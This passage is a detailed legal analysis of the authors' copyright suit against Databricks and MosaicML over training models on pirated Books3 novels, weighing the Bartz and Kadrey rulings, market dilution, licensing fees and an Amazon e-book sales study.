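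A ruling from the Ninth Circuit would settle the disagreement for both judges and for Judge Breyer. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the *Kadrey* authors have asked for permission to appeal, citing the divergent rulings. The Third Circuit decided *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* on 29 September 2026, and the Copyright Alliance cites that decision in its brief against OpenAI. However, *Ross* did not involve a pirate library, because Ross bought its training memos from a supplier.

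### How far *Bartz* helps the authors

According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Mosaic authors cite *Bartz* for the proposition that no use of pirated materials can ever be fair. The *Bartz* order contradicts that. Judge Alsup held that Anthropic's training was fair use even though the company had trained models on parts of Books3 and of the other two pirate collections. If Judge Breyer follows him, MosaicML could be liable for downloading *Ghost Walk* even though training MPT-7B on it was lawful.

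The Electronic Frontier Foundation is right that the passage about pirate sites did not decide the case. But it goes too far in saying that *Bartz* left undisturbed a settled rule that a download for a transformative purpose is itself transformative. It quotes *Kadrey* in support, but that decision came two days after *Bartz* and openly disagreed with it. Judge Alsup also rejected Anthropic's claim that the library was excused because some of the books would eventually be used for training. CCIA's introduction accurately cites *Bartz* and *Kadrey* as holding that training is fair use, but only for that point, which does not help much against a motion apparently about how the companies acquired the books.

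The most accurate reading is between these positions. *Bartz* holds that training does not excuse a general-purpose library of pirated books, but leaves open whether it can excuse a pirated copy used only for training. Judge Alsup would probably have said that it cannot, while Judge Chhabria said that it can.

The authors also face a procedural difficulty that their counterparts in *Bartz* did not. Only Anthropic had asked for summary judgment there, so Judge Alsup accepted the authors' version of the facts. The Mosaic authors have filed their own motion. If the evidence reasonably allows two explanations of why MosaicML downloaded Books3, Judge Breyer must assume the innocent one when he considers that motion. Judge Alsup denied Anthropic summary judgment over its pirated books, but his ruling does not show that authors can win summary judgment themselves. Anthropic settled before the trial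 he had ordered.

### Would a rule about sources block public datasets?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress describe the authors' argument as a "data provenance requirement", under which training could be fair only if the developer had licensed or lawfully acquired every copy in its dataset. They warn that such a requirement would affect much more than books. Researchers rely on public collections that other people compiled from the web, such as ImageNet for pictures and Common Crawl for web pages. The groups cite Stefan Baack's research for Mozilla, which found that at least 64% of the language models published between 2019 and 2023 were built with Common Crawl data.

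Common Crawl holds more than 9.5 petabytes of data, some of it collected over a decade ago. Nobody could trace the owners of all that data and license it. Developers would have to leave out works whose owners can't be found, and the groups expect that only the richest companies could afford to license the rest.

This objection is strong against the rule they describe, but weaker against the rule Judge Alsup had in mind. He doubted only the copying of works from pirate sites when they were available lawfully. Most people whose pages are in Common Crawl put those pages online themselves. Pirated text that a general crawl happens to pick up resembles the pirated pictures in *Perfect 10*. Books3, however, came entirely from a pirate library, and its public documentation said so. MosaicML could have left the books out and kept the rest of RedPajama, so Judge Breyer could rule against these downloads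 without endangering web datasets.

The groups also assume that the alternative is licensing, which they consider circular and impractical. But Anthropic bought its print books rather than licensing them, and Judge Alsup let it scan and train on them without any author's permission. A rule modeled on *Bartz* would have required MosaicML to buy one copy of each book, not to negotiate with thousands of writers.

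That would still have been expensive for a startup. At an assumed $10 a book, buying everything in Books3 would have cost nearly $2 million before any scanning, about ten times what MosaicML spent on the main training run for MPT-7B. This supports the groups' argument about small developers, but MosaicML could have bought fewer books or trained on ones in the public domain.

Their other objection is that a rule about sources would bring good faith back into fair use. The Supreme Court has called skepticism about considering bad faith "justifiable". The Ninth Circuit said in *Perfect 10* that someone claiming fair use must generally act in good faith, and Judge Chhabria described the law as in flux. But a judge can apply a rule about sources without asking what anyone believed, because it depends on facts such as whether *Last Night at the Lobster* was on sale in April 2023 and whether MosaicML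 paid for a copy. Judge Alsup said that bad faith was not the basis for his decision and would matter only to whether any infringement was willful.

In the OpenAI litigation, the Copyright Alliance argues that *knowingly* using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. This argument is riskier because it gives weight to the developer's state of mind, an approach the Electronic Frontier Foundation says the Supreme Court would reject.

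### Whether MosaicML kept a library

If Judge Breyer follows *Kadrey*, whether each download was fair depends on the training it served. This helps the companies with RedPajama-Books, because MosaicML used it mainly for general models. Books3 is harder to defend, because the only training they publicly admit doing with their separate copy is fine-tuning StoryWriter, which is their weakest case for transformative use. If that training was unfair, they have no basis under *Kadrey* for excusing the download.

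If he follows *Bartz*, he has to ask what the files were for besides training. The public evidence on RedPajama-Books points mostly to training. MosaicML started training on it within weeks of downloading it. Databricks and MosaicML admit there were copies in cloud storage, which fits how MosaicML streamed text to its GPUs. Judge Alsup counted similar working copies, including cleaned and tokenized ones, as part of training.

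Nothing in the public filings shows that MosaicML cataloged the books for its staff or planned to keep them forever, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's collection was also far larger than Books3, which accounts for fewer than 200,000 of the more than seven million copies Anthropic pirated. But Judge Alsup objected to keeping pirated books for whatever uses might come up, and his reasoning did not depend on the size of the collection.

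The copy of Books3 is again the harder case. MosaicML needed the whole dataset to pick out the fiction for StoryWriter, but not afterwards. If it then deleted the rest, its conduct looks like preparation for training, but if it kept everything, the authors can argue that it was building a stock of books for later projects. The authors' novels were probably in the part that MosaicML used.

Some signs suggest that the files were kept. The redacted evidence for the authors' DBRX claim includes messages employees sent in the months after MosaicML released the MPT models, and something employees did after Hugging Face removed Books3 in October 2023. Saving a copy because the public one had disappeared would look a lot like building a library. Running another test to plan a new model would be easier to defend. Judge Chhabria accepted that kind of test. Judge Alsup might too, because a test model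 is also trained on the text, but he did not decide the status of copies made for purposes other than training.

Still, what Databricks did in late 2023 is only weak evidence of why MosaicML downloaded the books that spring. An engineer can download a dataset for one training run and never get around to deleting it. Anthropic's own documents, by contrast, showed that it wanted a permanent collection.

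The companies may have made this issue harder for themselves by denying that certain redacted activities were part of DBRX development. If those activities involved the authors' books, the companies need another purpose to justify them. Each unrelated project that used the same files makes those files more like the general-purpose resource that Anthropic kept.

The companies also have to prove what the copies were for, since fair use is their defense. Anthropic resisted disclosing which pirated books it had trained on, and Judge Alsup held the gaps in the record against it. Judge Breyer can see the redacted evidence. If it does not show why the companies kept Books3 after StoryWriter was finished, he has good reason to deny their motion on those copies, even if he accepts that the training was fair.

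## Which kinds of market harm count in law

The fourth fair use factor is "the effect of the use upon the potential market for or value ...". In 1985 the Supreme Court called it the most important of the four. The Mosaic authors will probably need a clear win on it if Judge Breyer finds the training highly transformative.

In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court held that the only relevant harm is substitution, meaning that people take the new work instead of the original. A scathing review can ruin a novel's sales, but those lost sales don't count because nobody reads the review in place of the novel. The Court also told judges to consider not only the defendant's copying but also what would happen if such copying became widespread.

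### Three ways to lose money on a novel

Authors who sue AI companies allege three kinds of harm. Suppose a novelist sells 10,000 copies a year at a royalty of $2 each, earning $20,000. Several companies then train models on the novel without asking.

1. The models repeat long passages of the novel to anyone who asks for them. If 300 people read it that way instead of buying it, the novelist loses $600.
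2. People use the models to write and sell new novels in the same genre. These copy no sentence, character or plot, but 2,000 readers buy one of them instead of the original, and the novelist loses $4,000. This is market dilution.
3. The companies would have paid the novelist $500 for permission to train on the book if they had thought they needed it. The novelist never gets that fee.

The harm from an unauthorized sequel is of the first kind, because a sequel that borrows an author's characters may well infringe. The Association of American Publishers cites *Salinger v. Colting*, in which a New York judge reasoned in 2009 that unauthorized sequels could harm the market for a genuine one, either by confusing readers or by making it less novel.

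The $4,000 for dilution is too high, because some of the competing novels would exist even if the companies had trained only on books in the public domain. Suppose those novels would have taken 1,500 of the 2,000 sales anyway. Copying copyrighted books then cost the novelist only the other 500 sales, or $1,000. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria thought courts should make this comparison. In a real case, the number would be very hard to estimate.

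### What *Kadrey* decided about each kind

The thirteen authors in *Kadrey*, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, argued mainly that Meta's models could repeat text from their books and that they had lost licensing fees for AI training. Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called both arguments "clear losers", for different reasons.

The argument about repeated text failed on the facts. Meta had trained its Llama models not to repeat what they had memorized. The authors' own expert could get no more than about 50 words of their books out of any model, and conceded that Llama would not reproduce "any significant percentage" of them. The Second Circuit had found no significant harm to authors from Google's book search, even though it could show scattered snippets adding up to 16% of a book. Judge Chhabria accepted that a model would threaten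 a book's sales if it gave readers large parts of the text, but Llama did not do that.

Judge Chhabria rejected lost licensing fees as a legally recognized market harm. The two sides had argued about whether a market for training licenses existed or would develop, but he thought it made no difference because authors have no legal right to control that market. Anyone who copies without permission could have paid for permission, so if the missing payment counted as harm, the copyright owner would win the fourth factor in every case.

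Judge Chhabria was far more receptive to market dilution, which the authors had barely argued. He reasoned that when someone buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person, the model's novel has substituted for the person's, even if the two share no sentences. He called this indirect substitution. Courts had rarely needed to consider it because they usually compared one book or song with another, and a single new work that is only loosely similar cannot take many sales. A language model, however, can produce "literally millions of secondary works" with very little human effort. Meta argued that this kind of harm had never decided a case before, and the judge answered that fair use is supposed to adapt to new technology.

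He expected some authors to suffer more than others. Readers who want Agatha Christie will still buy her books, but a flood of machine-written mysteries might keep the next Christie from getting noticed. He thought typical romance and spy novels were vulnerable, and news articles and gardening books more vulnerable than most fiction, since readers may care less about who wrote them. This could be a problem for some of the Mosaic plaintiffs, because he expected established novelists with loyal readers to lose least.

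Judge Chhabria also considered the profit motive. He found it hard to imagine that a company could fairly use copyrighted books to build a tool worth billions of dollars that also floods the market for those books. But he thought that training a model for a nonprofit purpose, such as medical research, might be fair despite some dilution. MosaicML gave its models away, but that may not make its use noncommercial. Meta also gave Llama away, and Chhabria still treated its use as commercial.

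### Why the *Kadrey* authors lost anyway

The authors did not mention dilution in their complaint or in their own motion for summary judgment. Meta's cross-motion included testimony from an expert who looked for a drop in the authors' sales after Llama 3's release and found no discernible effect. In reply, the authors briefly cited a report by one of their experts that discussed news articles about AI-written books on Amazon.

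Meta had the burden of proof, and its expert could not rule out future harm. But the authors had offered no data against that evidence, so Judge Chhabria decided the factor for Meta. They argued that he could simply infer the harm, as the Second Circuit had done in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). In that case, a website had let people download complete copies of books for free, and it took no study to see that some of them would otherwise have paid. To infer dilution, he would have had to assume five things:

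1. Llama itself, and not just some other model, can write such books.
2. People will use it to write them.
3. Readers will buy those books instead of books by human authors.
4. They will buy them instead of these plaintiffs' books in particular.
5. Llama is meaningfully better at writing them because Meta trained it on copyrighted work.

The first item is slightly at odds with the rule about widespread copying. If a judge must consider the effect of every developer copying books, it should matter little whether the harm comes from Llama or from a rival trained the same way. The Mosaic authors have good reason to press this point, because many later models write much better than MPT-7B.

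Even so, he required little evidence. He wrote that if the plaintiffs had presented "any evidence that a jury could use" to find dilution, the issue would have gone to a jury. He also thought that authors with a better record would often win the whole fair use dispute on dilution. The plaintiffs before him had made the mistake of leaving it out, but the Mosaic authors at least argue it over several pages of their opposition.

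### The schoolchildren in *Bartz*

Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already rejected dilution in his 2025 *Bartz* order. The authors in that case predicted that training would produce an explosion of competing works. Even assuming they were right, he wrote, their complaint was no different from a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well" would lead to more competing books. In his view, the Copyright Act does not exist "to protect authors against competition".

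Judge Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy" because children who learn to write will each produce a few books over a lifetime, while one person with a language model can produce a vast number with hardly any effort. He was right about the difference in scale, and the analogy also leaves out the copying. Learning from a novel doesn't infringe its copyright, but a school that copied whole novels for its pupils without permission would need a legal defense.

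The Electronic Frontier Foundation offers a better version of the analogy because its example includes borrowing from protected work. The fantasy writer Naomi Novik told Congress in 2014 that she learned her craft by writing fan fiction, which uses characters and settings from other people's stories. She later published novels that compete with other fantasy novels. The group argues that under the Mosaic authors' theory, that later competition would have counted against her fan fiction. But one writer's later career can hardly flood a market, and Judge Chhabria said the law might tolerate a little competition when the use is transformative.

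The disagreement between the two judges could determine whether the Mosaic case needs a trial on market harm. Judge Alsup considered dilution irrelevant as a matter of law, so no study of book sales could have helped the authors. If Judge Breyer follows him, a dispute between economists about dilution is not material and cannot prevent summary judgment for the companies. If Judge Breyer follows Judge Chhabria, a reasonable dispute between economists is probably enough to prevent it.

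### The Copyright Office's report

The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, supported the dilution theory in May 2025, the month before both rulings. In the third part of its report on AI, it wrote that the speed and scale of AI output "pose a serious risk of diluting markets for works of the same kind". It expected authors to face more competition for sales and their books to become harder for readers to find. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory". Edward Lee, a law professor who runs the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, stressed that admission in his post *Why copyright dilution, endorsed by the Copyright Office's Report* (2025). No federal court had adopted the theory then.

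The Office thought that lost licensing fees should count where developers can get licenses or probably will be able to, and that the market-harm factor may favor developers where licensing is not feasible. Judges do not have to follow the Office's reading of fair use, though they may find it persuasive. The publishers were still citing the Office's report as a pre-publication version in August 2026.

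The table applies the three views to the invented novelist, assuming that the novelist can prove each loss and that a working market for training licenses exists.

| Loss | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 from repeated text | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| $1,000 from dilution | Does not count | Counts | Counts |
| $500 in lost fees | Does not count | Does not count | Counts |
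| **Harm the judge would consider** | **$600** | **$1,600** | **$2,100** |

These sums show why the legal question matters so much to authors, although they are not damages and judges do not decide fair use by dollar totals. Under *Bartz*, a model that never repeats a book counts as causing no market harm, however many readers its output takes away.

### Whether the wording of section 107 covers dilution

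The companies say in their motion that output can harm a book's market only if it is substantially similar to the book. The publishers argue that harm from other output counts too, because Congress wrote "effect" in the fair use statute without limiting it to any particular kind. Substantial similarity is the test for whether one work infringes another, and the publishers object that using it here would confuse that test with the one for fair use.

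The *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026) argues that because Congress referred to the market for "the copyrighted work", a judge should consider whether this use of the books replaces them, not whether a technology changes the market in which they compete.

Neither reading settles the matter, because the statute fits AI training badly. In most fair use cases, the work that copies from the original is also the work that competes with it, such as a parody or a sequel. MosaicML's copies sat on cloud servers where no reader would see them, and any competition comes from new text that a model's users produce later. The statute's wording could cover an indirect effect like this, but it doesn't specify how indirect the effect can be.

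CCIA and its allies have a good argument about causation. Millions of authors whose books nobody used for training face the same competition from AI-written novels as the five plaintiffs. CCIA and its allies argue that if the harm comes whether or not a company copies a particular book, copying that book did not cause it. This is plainly right for a single book, since leaving one novel out of the training data would have made no noticeable difference to what MPT-7B can write.

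The authors' best answer to the causation argument is that a judge has to consider the effect of letting developers in general copy copyrighted books. Without any of those books, models would probably write worse novels. Judge Chhabria found plenty of evidence in *Kadrey* that books improve a model's creativity and its ability to write at length. It also makes sense that authors whose books nobody copied have no claim, however many sales they lose, because copyright protects only against copying. The causation argument therefore doesn't defeat the authors' theory, but it makes the theory depend heavily on what happens when everyone copies.

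The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress object that copyright gives no one the right to a genre. In their example, Julia Quinn might earn less if readers bought other romances written with an AI model, but she could not stop those books or demand a share of the money unless they copied protected parts of her Bridgerton novels. The groups cite *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which the Second Circuit considered a reader who finds a fact in a snippet and no longer needs the book. The author may lose a sale, but that loss did not count because nobody owns facts. The groups argue that sales lost to books that share only a genre or a style do not count either.

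This objection is serious but incomplete, because the Mosaic authors are not trying to stop anyone from selling a romance. They want Judge Breyer to decide whether MosaicML could copy their books for free to build its models. Judge Chhabria connected copying to market competition by finding that a model competes better because it learned from authors' protected expression. In the snippet example, by contrast, the reader wanted only the fact. The dispute over dilution is mainly about whether that connection is enough, and Judge Breyer could reasonably decide it either way.

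The same groups also say that the theory blames a toolmaker for what its customers do. They cite *Cox v. Sony* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a company does not infringe merely by providing a service it knows some people will use to infringe. *Cox* is of limited help because it was about responsibility for other people's infringement, and the motions before Judge Breyer are about copies that MosaicML made itself. Customers' use of the models matters only as evidence of whether that copying was fair.

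In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court told judges to consider the public benefits of copying, especially to the creation of new expression, as well as the losses. If MPT-30B helped a thousand people write novels, those novels would both benefit the public and cause the dilution. CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice argue that the dilution theory therefore penalizes training for doing what copyright is meant to encourage. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria gave Meta slight credit for helping people create new work and gave little weight to other uses, such as help with taxes. He did not explain how to weigh that credit against proven dilution, because the authors in that case had not proved any.

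### What the appeals courts have decided

CCIA and its allies wrote in August 2026 that neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit, the two courts that bind Judge Breyer, had adopted dilution. They also called Judge Chhabria's discussion of the theory dicta, which is fair, since he would have ruled for Meta whether or not the theory was sound. The Third Circuit's later decision in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* did not involve a generative model.

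The lack of an appeals court decision is weak evidence against the theory, because the technology is new. The groups cite no case in which either court rejected dilution for a model that generates text. The Ninth Circuit's older decisions on competition are a bigger problem for the authors. In *Sega v. Accolade*, the court distinguished taking over the market for a work from a use that "simply enables the copier to enter the market for works of the same type". In *Connectix*, it accepted that Sony would lose some money to the rival program, but called the program a legitimate competitor and said copyright gave Sony no monopoly over devices for playing its games.

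The line from *Sega*, read literally, covers StoryWriter, because MosaicML copied novels and the resulting model let people enter the market for novels. Judge Alsup cited that part of *Sega* when he rejected the dilution argument in *Bartz*.

The Mosaic authors answer that these cases concern only the "functional or non-expressive elements of computer code". Judge Chhabria similarly reasoned that Accolade's and Connectix's products did not benefit from any creative expression in the code they copied. Because a model does benefit from the expression in novels, he did not consider its competition "legitimate" in the same sense. CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice reply that the decisions depended on the difference between replacing a work and competing with it, not on the work being software.

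Although the groups probably have the better reading of the sentence in *Sega*, the authors have the better reading of the case as a whole. The Ninth Circuit was writing about a company that had written its own games, and had no reason to consider a product trained to write using the works it will compete with. A trial judge can treat that difference as important without defying the Ninth Circuit, but it is also a good reason for a cautious judge to leave the new theory to that court.

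Other judges in the district may soon also have to decide whether copyright law recognizes market dilution as a harm. In an April brief in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argued that it does not.

If Judge Breyer accepts dilution, it is most likely to matter for StoryWriter. In a footnote in *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria wrote that training a model built to produce works that compete with its training data would probably still be somewhat transformative, but could be less so than training a general model. The authors would then need less evidence of market harm to outweigh the purpose of the copying. Judge Chhabria had seen no sign that Meta built Llama to write competing books, which would be harder to say of MosaicML and StoryWriter.

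### Edward Lee's constitutional objection

In a February 2026 article in the Chicago-Kent Journal of Intellectual Property, Lee argues that counting market dilution as harm would be unconstitutional even if the statute allowed it. Lee summarized the argument in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New Paper* (2026). CCIA and its allies cite the article to Judge Breyer.

The Constitution lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in "their respective writings". Lee reasons that a novel by someone else is not the author's writing if it copies nothing protected, so the law cannot count that novel as a harm to the author.

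The other part is about free speech. In *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), the Supreme Court said copyright law normally needs no separate First Amendment review, because limits such as fair use already protect speech. That can change if lawmakers alter the "traditional contours" of copyright. Lee believes the dilution theory would alter them. Courts would then have to apply strict scrutiny, under which a restriction on speech survives only if it is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, and speculation about harm is not enough. Lee also calls the theory viewpoint discrimination, because it singles out people who believe in AI tools and use them.

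The first part seems wrong about what the authors would gain. If Stewart O'Nan won on dilution, he still could not stop anyone from selling an AI-written novel about a restaurant's last night. He would win a claim over copies of *Last Night at the Lobster*, which he wrote. The AI-written novels would only be evidence about whether that copying was fair.

The charge of viewpoint discrimination is weaker still, because the rule would depend on how the developer got its training data, not on what anyone says with the model. A model trained on licensed or public-domain books could produce the same novels, with the same opinions, and nobody would owe the five authors anything.

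The concern about new speech is stronger. If developers have to pay for books, some may build worse models or none, which would hurt people who would have used those models to write. Judge Chhabria replied that developers who lose on fair use usually have to pay for a license, not shut down, and he called the idea that such rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous". His reply is more convincing for Meta than for a startup like MosaicML.

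Judge Breyer will probably not decide the constitutional question. Even CCIA and its allies say he need not analyze it in detail, because they think ordinary copyright law already excludes dilution. The question could still influence him a little, since judges often prefer a reading of a statute that avoids constitutional doubts.

### Whether a lost license fee is a harm

The authors also argue in their opposition that the companies could have paid for licenses. The obvious objection is that this argument is circular in the way Judge Chhabria described. An author is entitled to a fee only if the use is unfair, so the lack of a fee cannot by itself prove that the use is unfair.

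The publishers' answer comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, the 1994 case about an oil company's photocopies. The Second Circuit recognized the circularity and counted only lost fees from markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Under that test, an author could not claim a lost fee that nobody would have offered. Publishers already sold permission to photocopy articles through the Copyright Clearance Center, so Texaco could easily have paid.

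The Association of American Publishers says that AI licensing now passes this test. Its brief lists deals that copyright owners have made with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, and says that the Copyright Clearance Center now sells collective licenses for AI systems. Many of the deals are for news or for showing text in search results, not for training on novels, so they are limited evidence of a market for the Mosaic authors' books. MosaicML also copied the books in April 2023, before the dated deals in the brief. The timing doesn't settle the question, however, because section 107 covers potential markets and *Texaco* covers those likely to develop.

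The publishers also say that *Kadrey* and *Bartz* failed even to acknowledge the duty to consider potential markets. That is unfair, because both judges understood the argument and rejected it. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup assumed that a market for training licenses could develop, but held that it was not one "the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit". He distinguished *Texaco* because, in his view, the publishers in that case had lost something the Act protected. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria thought the existence of a market was irrelevant.

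They also had binding authority to support them. Judge Chhabria relied on *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School* (2020), in which a company that licenses music had sued over a school choir's arrangements. The Ninth Circuit refused to count the lost license fees because the choir's use was transformative. That decision is compatible with *Texaco*, because the *Texaco* court did not consider the photocopying transformative. *Texaco* also comes from another circuit, so only *Tresóna* binds Judge Breyer.

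Lost licensing fees are therefore the weakest of the authors' theories for the general models. If Judge Breyer finds that training MPT-7B was transformative, *Tresóna* excludes the fees, no matter how many licenses other companies have bought. If he finds that training StoryWriter was not transformative, *Tresóna* would not exclude them, and he could apply the reasoning of *Texaco*. But the authors would then already have won the first factor for that model, so they would have less need of the theory.

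Judge Chhabria refused to count lost licensing fees as market harm, though he predicted that AI companies would generally have to pay such fees. In his view, a developer owes them only after it loses on fair use, so they can't be a reason for it to lose. An author must first show some other harm, such as lost book sales. If that harm makes the copying unfair, the developer needs permission, and the author can charge for it. He thought a licensing market would then develop quickly, since Meta had wanted to license books before it found the negotiations too difficult.

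## Whether the evidence shows harm to the authors' markets

If Judge Breyer accepts market dilution as a legal harm, he still has to decide whether AI-written books have reduced these five authors' sales, or probably will. The evidence that such books hurt some novelists is much stronger than when *Kadrey* was decided in June 2025, but very little of it concerns MosaicML's models.

### What the sides have shown about sales and use

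The Association of American Publishers and its allies filed the August brief that discusses market harm most extensively. It cites the authors' exhibits and a declaration by one of the companies' experts, but it gives no sales figure for any of the five authors and names no economist from the case. Its evidence of lost sales comes from published studies and news reports about the book market as a whole.

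The parties may still have such evidence. Much of the record is under seal, so outside groups cannot read it, and authors usually keep their royalty statements private. But a documented fall in the plaintiffs' own sales would be the most direct answer to *Kadrey*, where Meta's expert looked for one and found none. The publishers criticize the companies' test for repeated text but don't mention a sales study by the companies either.

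The best public measure of the models' reach is MosaicML's count of more than three million downloads of MPT-7B and its variants by late June 2023. That count doesn't show how many novels people wrote with the models, because one engineer may download a model many times, and most people who wanted a general model probably had no plans to write fiction. Anyone who downloaded StoryWriter could run it privately, so MosaicML would normally have no record of what they wrote with it. Both sides may be unable to say how many novels StoryWriter has produced, if any.

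The parties also seem to disagree about how good StoryWriter's writing is, which matters more for market harm than for the purpose of the copying.

### Tests for repeated text

In the New York litigation, OpenAI (2026) could check what its customers had received. It told the court in September that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs, or seven in ten million, repeated text from the plaintiffs' books. The repeated text was typically a few dozen words long.

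Databricks and MosaicML can't produce a figure like that for models that people run on their own machines, so they have to rely on laboratory tests, such as the one their expert Evans described. The publishers object that the test was unrealistic and argue that the method was not "naturally suited" to story-writing tools. They take that phrase from *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper that found fine-tuning can make leading models recall copyrighted books word for word.

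The objection is reasonable for StoryWriter, which MosaicML made by fine-tuning, although the paper tested much larger models. Either side could run a similar test on StoryWriter, because its weights are public. If the model produced whole pages of *Ghost Walk*, the authors would have evidence of a harm that counts under both *Bartz* and *Kadrey* and would not need the dilution theory.

### The study of 14,419 e-books

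The main new evidence for dilution is a study of self-published novels on Amazon. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether books containing AI-written text were taking sales and revenue from books without any. Tuhin Chakrabarty is a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, and co-author Jane Ginsburg is a professor at Columbia Law School.

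The study worked like this:

1. The researchers started with self-published genre fiction released between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out books with almost no sales activity. They drew a random sample of 15,000, matched to the mix of genres among new releases, and 14,419 had usable sales data.
2. They obtained the full text of each book and ran it through Pangram, an AI detector. A book's score was the share of its passages that Pangram did not label as human-written.
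3. They matched the books to daily sales up to 29 June 2026. The data came from one of the five biggest publishers, which tracks about 500,000 Amazon titles.
4. To compare older and newer books fairly, they counted each book's pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale.

They sorted the books into three groups:

| | No AI text | Up to 25% AI text | More than 25% AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of books | 62.9% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
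| Share of copies sold | 71.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of revenue | 72.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |

The average book in the last group therefore sold about half as many copies as the average book with no AI text. Moving the 25% cutoff anywhere between 10% and 50% did not change the basic pattern.

Books with more than 25% AI text had almost no sales in early 2023 but accounted for about 20% of all sales in the sample by the second quarter of 2026. A few sold very well, and the most successful earned $643,000 on 80,431 sales in its first year, before Amazon's commission.

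Average revenue per book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genre groups. Among books with no AI text, it was lower in seven of the eight. Books with no AI text also held about 88% of the top 25 sales ranks where AI-written books were least common, but 63% where they were most common.

### How far the study supports dilution

The study's most striking growth figures are a little misleading. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the catalog grew 38-fold while quarterly revenue grew only ninefold, but the catalog figure is a running total that starts in the first quarter of 2023. Even if authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the total would have grown thirteenfold by early 2026. Quarterly revenue per book would probably have fallen too, because books usually sell best when new and the sample contained more old ones each year.

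Comparing each book's first 90 days avoids this problem, so it is much better evidence. It also shows that books with no AI text earned less, so the average did not fall only because poorly selling AI books joined the pool.

But the mix of books with no AI text may also have changed. More beginners may have entered, or successful authors may have started using AI and so moved out of this group. Either would lower the average without any author losing a reader. Revenue per book also rose in 2024, when AI-written books were already spreading, before falling in 2025. The researchers describe their comparisons as "associational", meaning they show two things moving together, not that one caused the other.

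Their best evidence against a general slump is the group containing fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror. AI text appeared there last and was least common, and average revenue for books without it rose by 35%. Science fiction fits this pattern less well. AI-written books gained top ranks especially fast in that group, yet average revenue across all its books rose by 4%, though it fell for those with no AI text.

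The detector's false positives are a smaller concern. Their reported rate is 0.04%. If that rate applied to each passage separately, a human-written novel split into 200 passages would have about an 8% chance of at least one false flag. Such errors could put some human-written books in the middle group, but very few in the group with more than 25% AI text.

The more serious problem for the Mosaic authors is that the study covers a different part of the market. Their best-known novels came from traditional publishers, but only about 0.3% of the sample did. Readers of self-published romance often want many similar books quickly, and Amazon's subscription service encourages them to try new ones. That makes romance an easy market for AI to enter, but a poor guide to demand for *Last Night at the Lobster*. The study helps Brian Keene even less, because he writes horror, which is in the one group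 where books without AI text earned more than books with it.

The researchers also looked for traces of existing books by searching the text for phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a very large sample of the web. Such phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning books with more than 25% AI text, 37.7% in the 50 top-earning books with no AI text, and 19.1% in 200 award-winning or nominated novels.

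This result is weak evidence of copying, because human-written bestsellers had nearly as much overlap. One of the study's examples is "my stomach flip-flopping like a fish out of water", a phrase no author could realistically claim to own. The researchers say the measure cannot show that a model copied any particular book.

### Research on authors who were already established

The economists Reimers and Waldfogel, of Cornell University and the University of Minnesota, were more optimistic, finding that AI "has not displaced authors active prior to LLMs". All five plaintiffs had published before ChatGPT appeared, so this finding applies to them more directly than the figures on new self-published books.

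The publishers cite the same research for its finding that monthly e-book releases have tripled since ChatGPT came out, but do not mention its finding on established authors. According to FlowingData, a website about statistics, the number rose from around 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 at the end of 2025. Amazon said its own figures showed less growth but would not release them. The two economists had expected romance to be the genre most exposed to AI, but found that it was nonfiction. They considered the new books a good thing overall because people were buying them, though in modest numbers.

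The two studies are compatible. Reimers and Waldfogel examined about ten million books but detected AI from 1,000-word previews, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues read a much smaller sample in full. A beginner releasing a first romance in 2025 may well earn less than a beginner did in 2023, while a novelist with loyal readers loses nothing. Judge Chhabria predicted roughly this pattern in *Kadrey*. The best evidence of dilution therefore concerns authors who are not suing MosaicML.

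Newer models might eventually threaten established authors too. Three of the four people behind the Amazon study also published the 2025 paper *Readers prefer outputs of AI trained on copyrighted books over expert human writers*. If that preference carries over to full-length novels, authors like Makkai and O'Nan could lose readers, even though current sales data do not show such a loss. The fourth factor covers potential markets, so the authors can rely on likely future harm. But they need more than a general expectation that models will improve.

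The publishers also cite news reports of AI-generated knockoffs on Amazon and Apple Books. These knockoffs can hurt the authors they imitate, especially if buyers are confused. But a knockoff that copies a book's title or story may be ordinary infringement, so it is poor evidence of dilution, which concerns harm from books that copy nothing.

### OpenAI's attempt to strike the study

Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that OpenAI asked the court in the New York litigation against it to strike both the Amazon study and an expert report based on the study. Lawyers for the authors responded, and on the same day lawyers from the same firm filed a notice with Judge Breyer about the "same disputed paper". The blog's summary does not give OpenAI's reasons or describe the notice's contents. Lawyers usually file a notice to inform a judge of something without asking for a ruling.

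OpenAI could plausibly object that it cannot check the results. The researchers published their code, but their agreement with the publisher bars them from publicly releasing the sales data, and the books are under copyright. But a court can order confidential access, so secrecy alone is not a strong reason to exclude a study. OpenAI could also point out that the data came from a large publisher. Publishers have an interest in the outcome of these cases, which is a reason to check the figures carefully but does not make them wrong.

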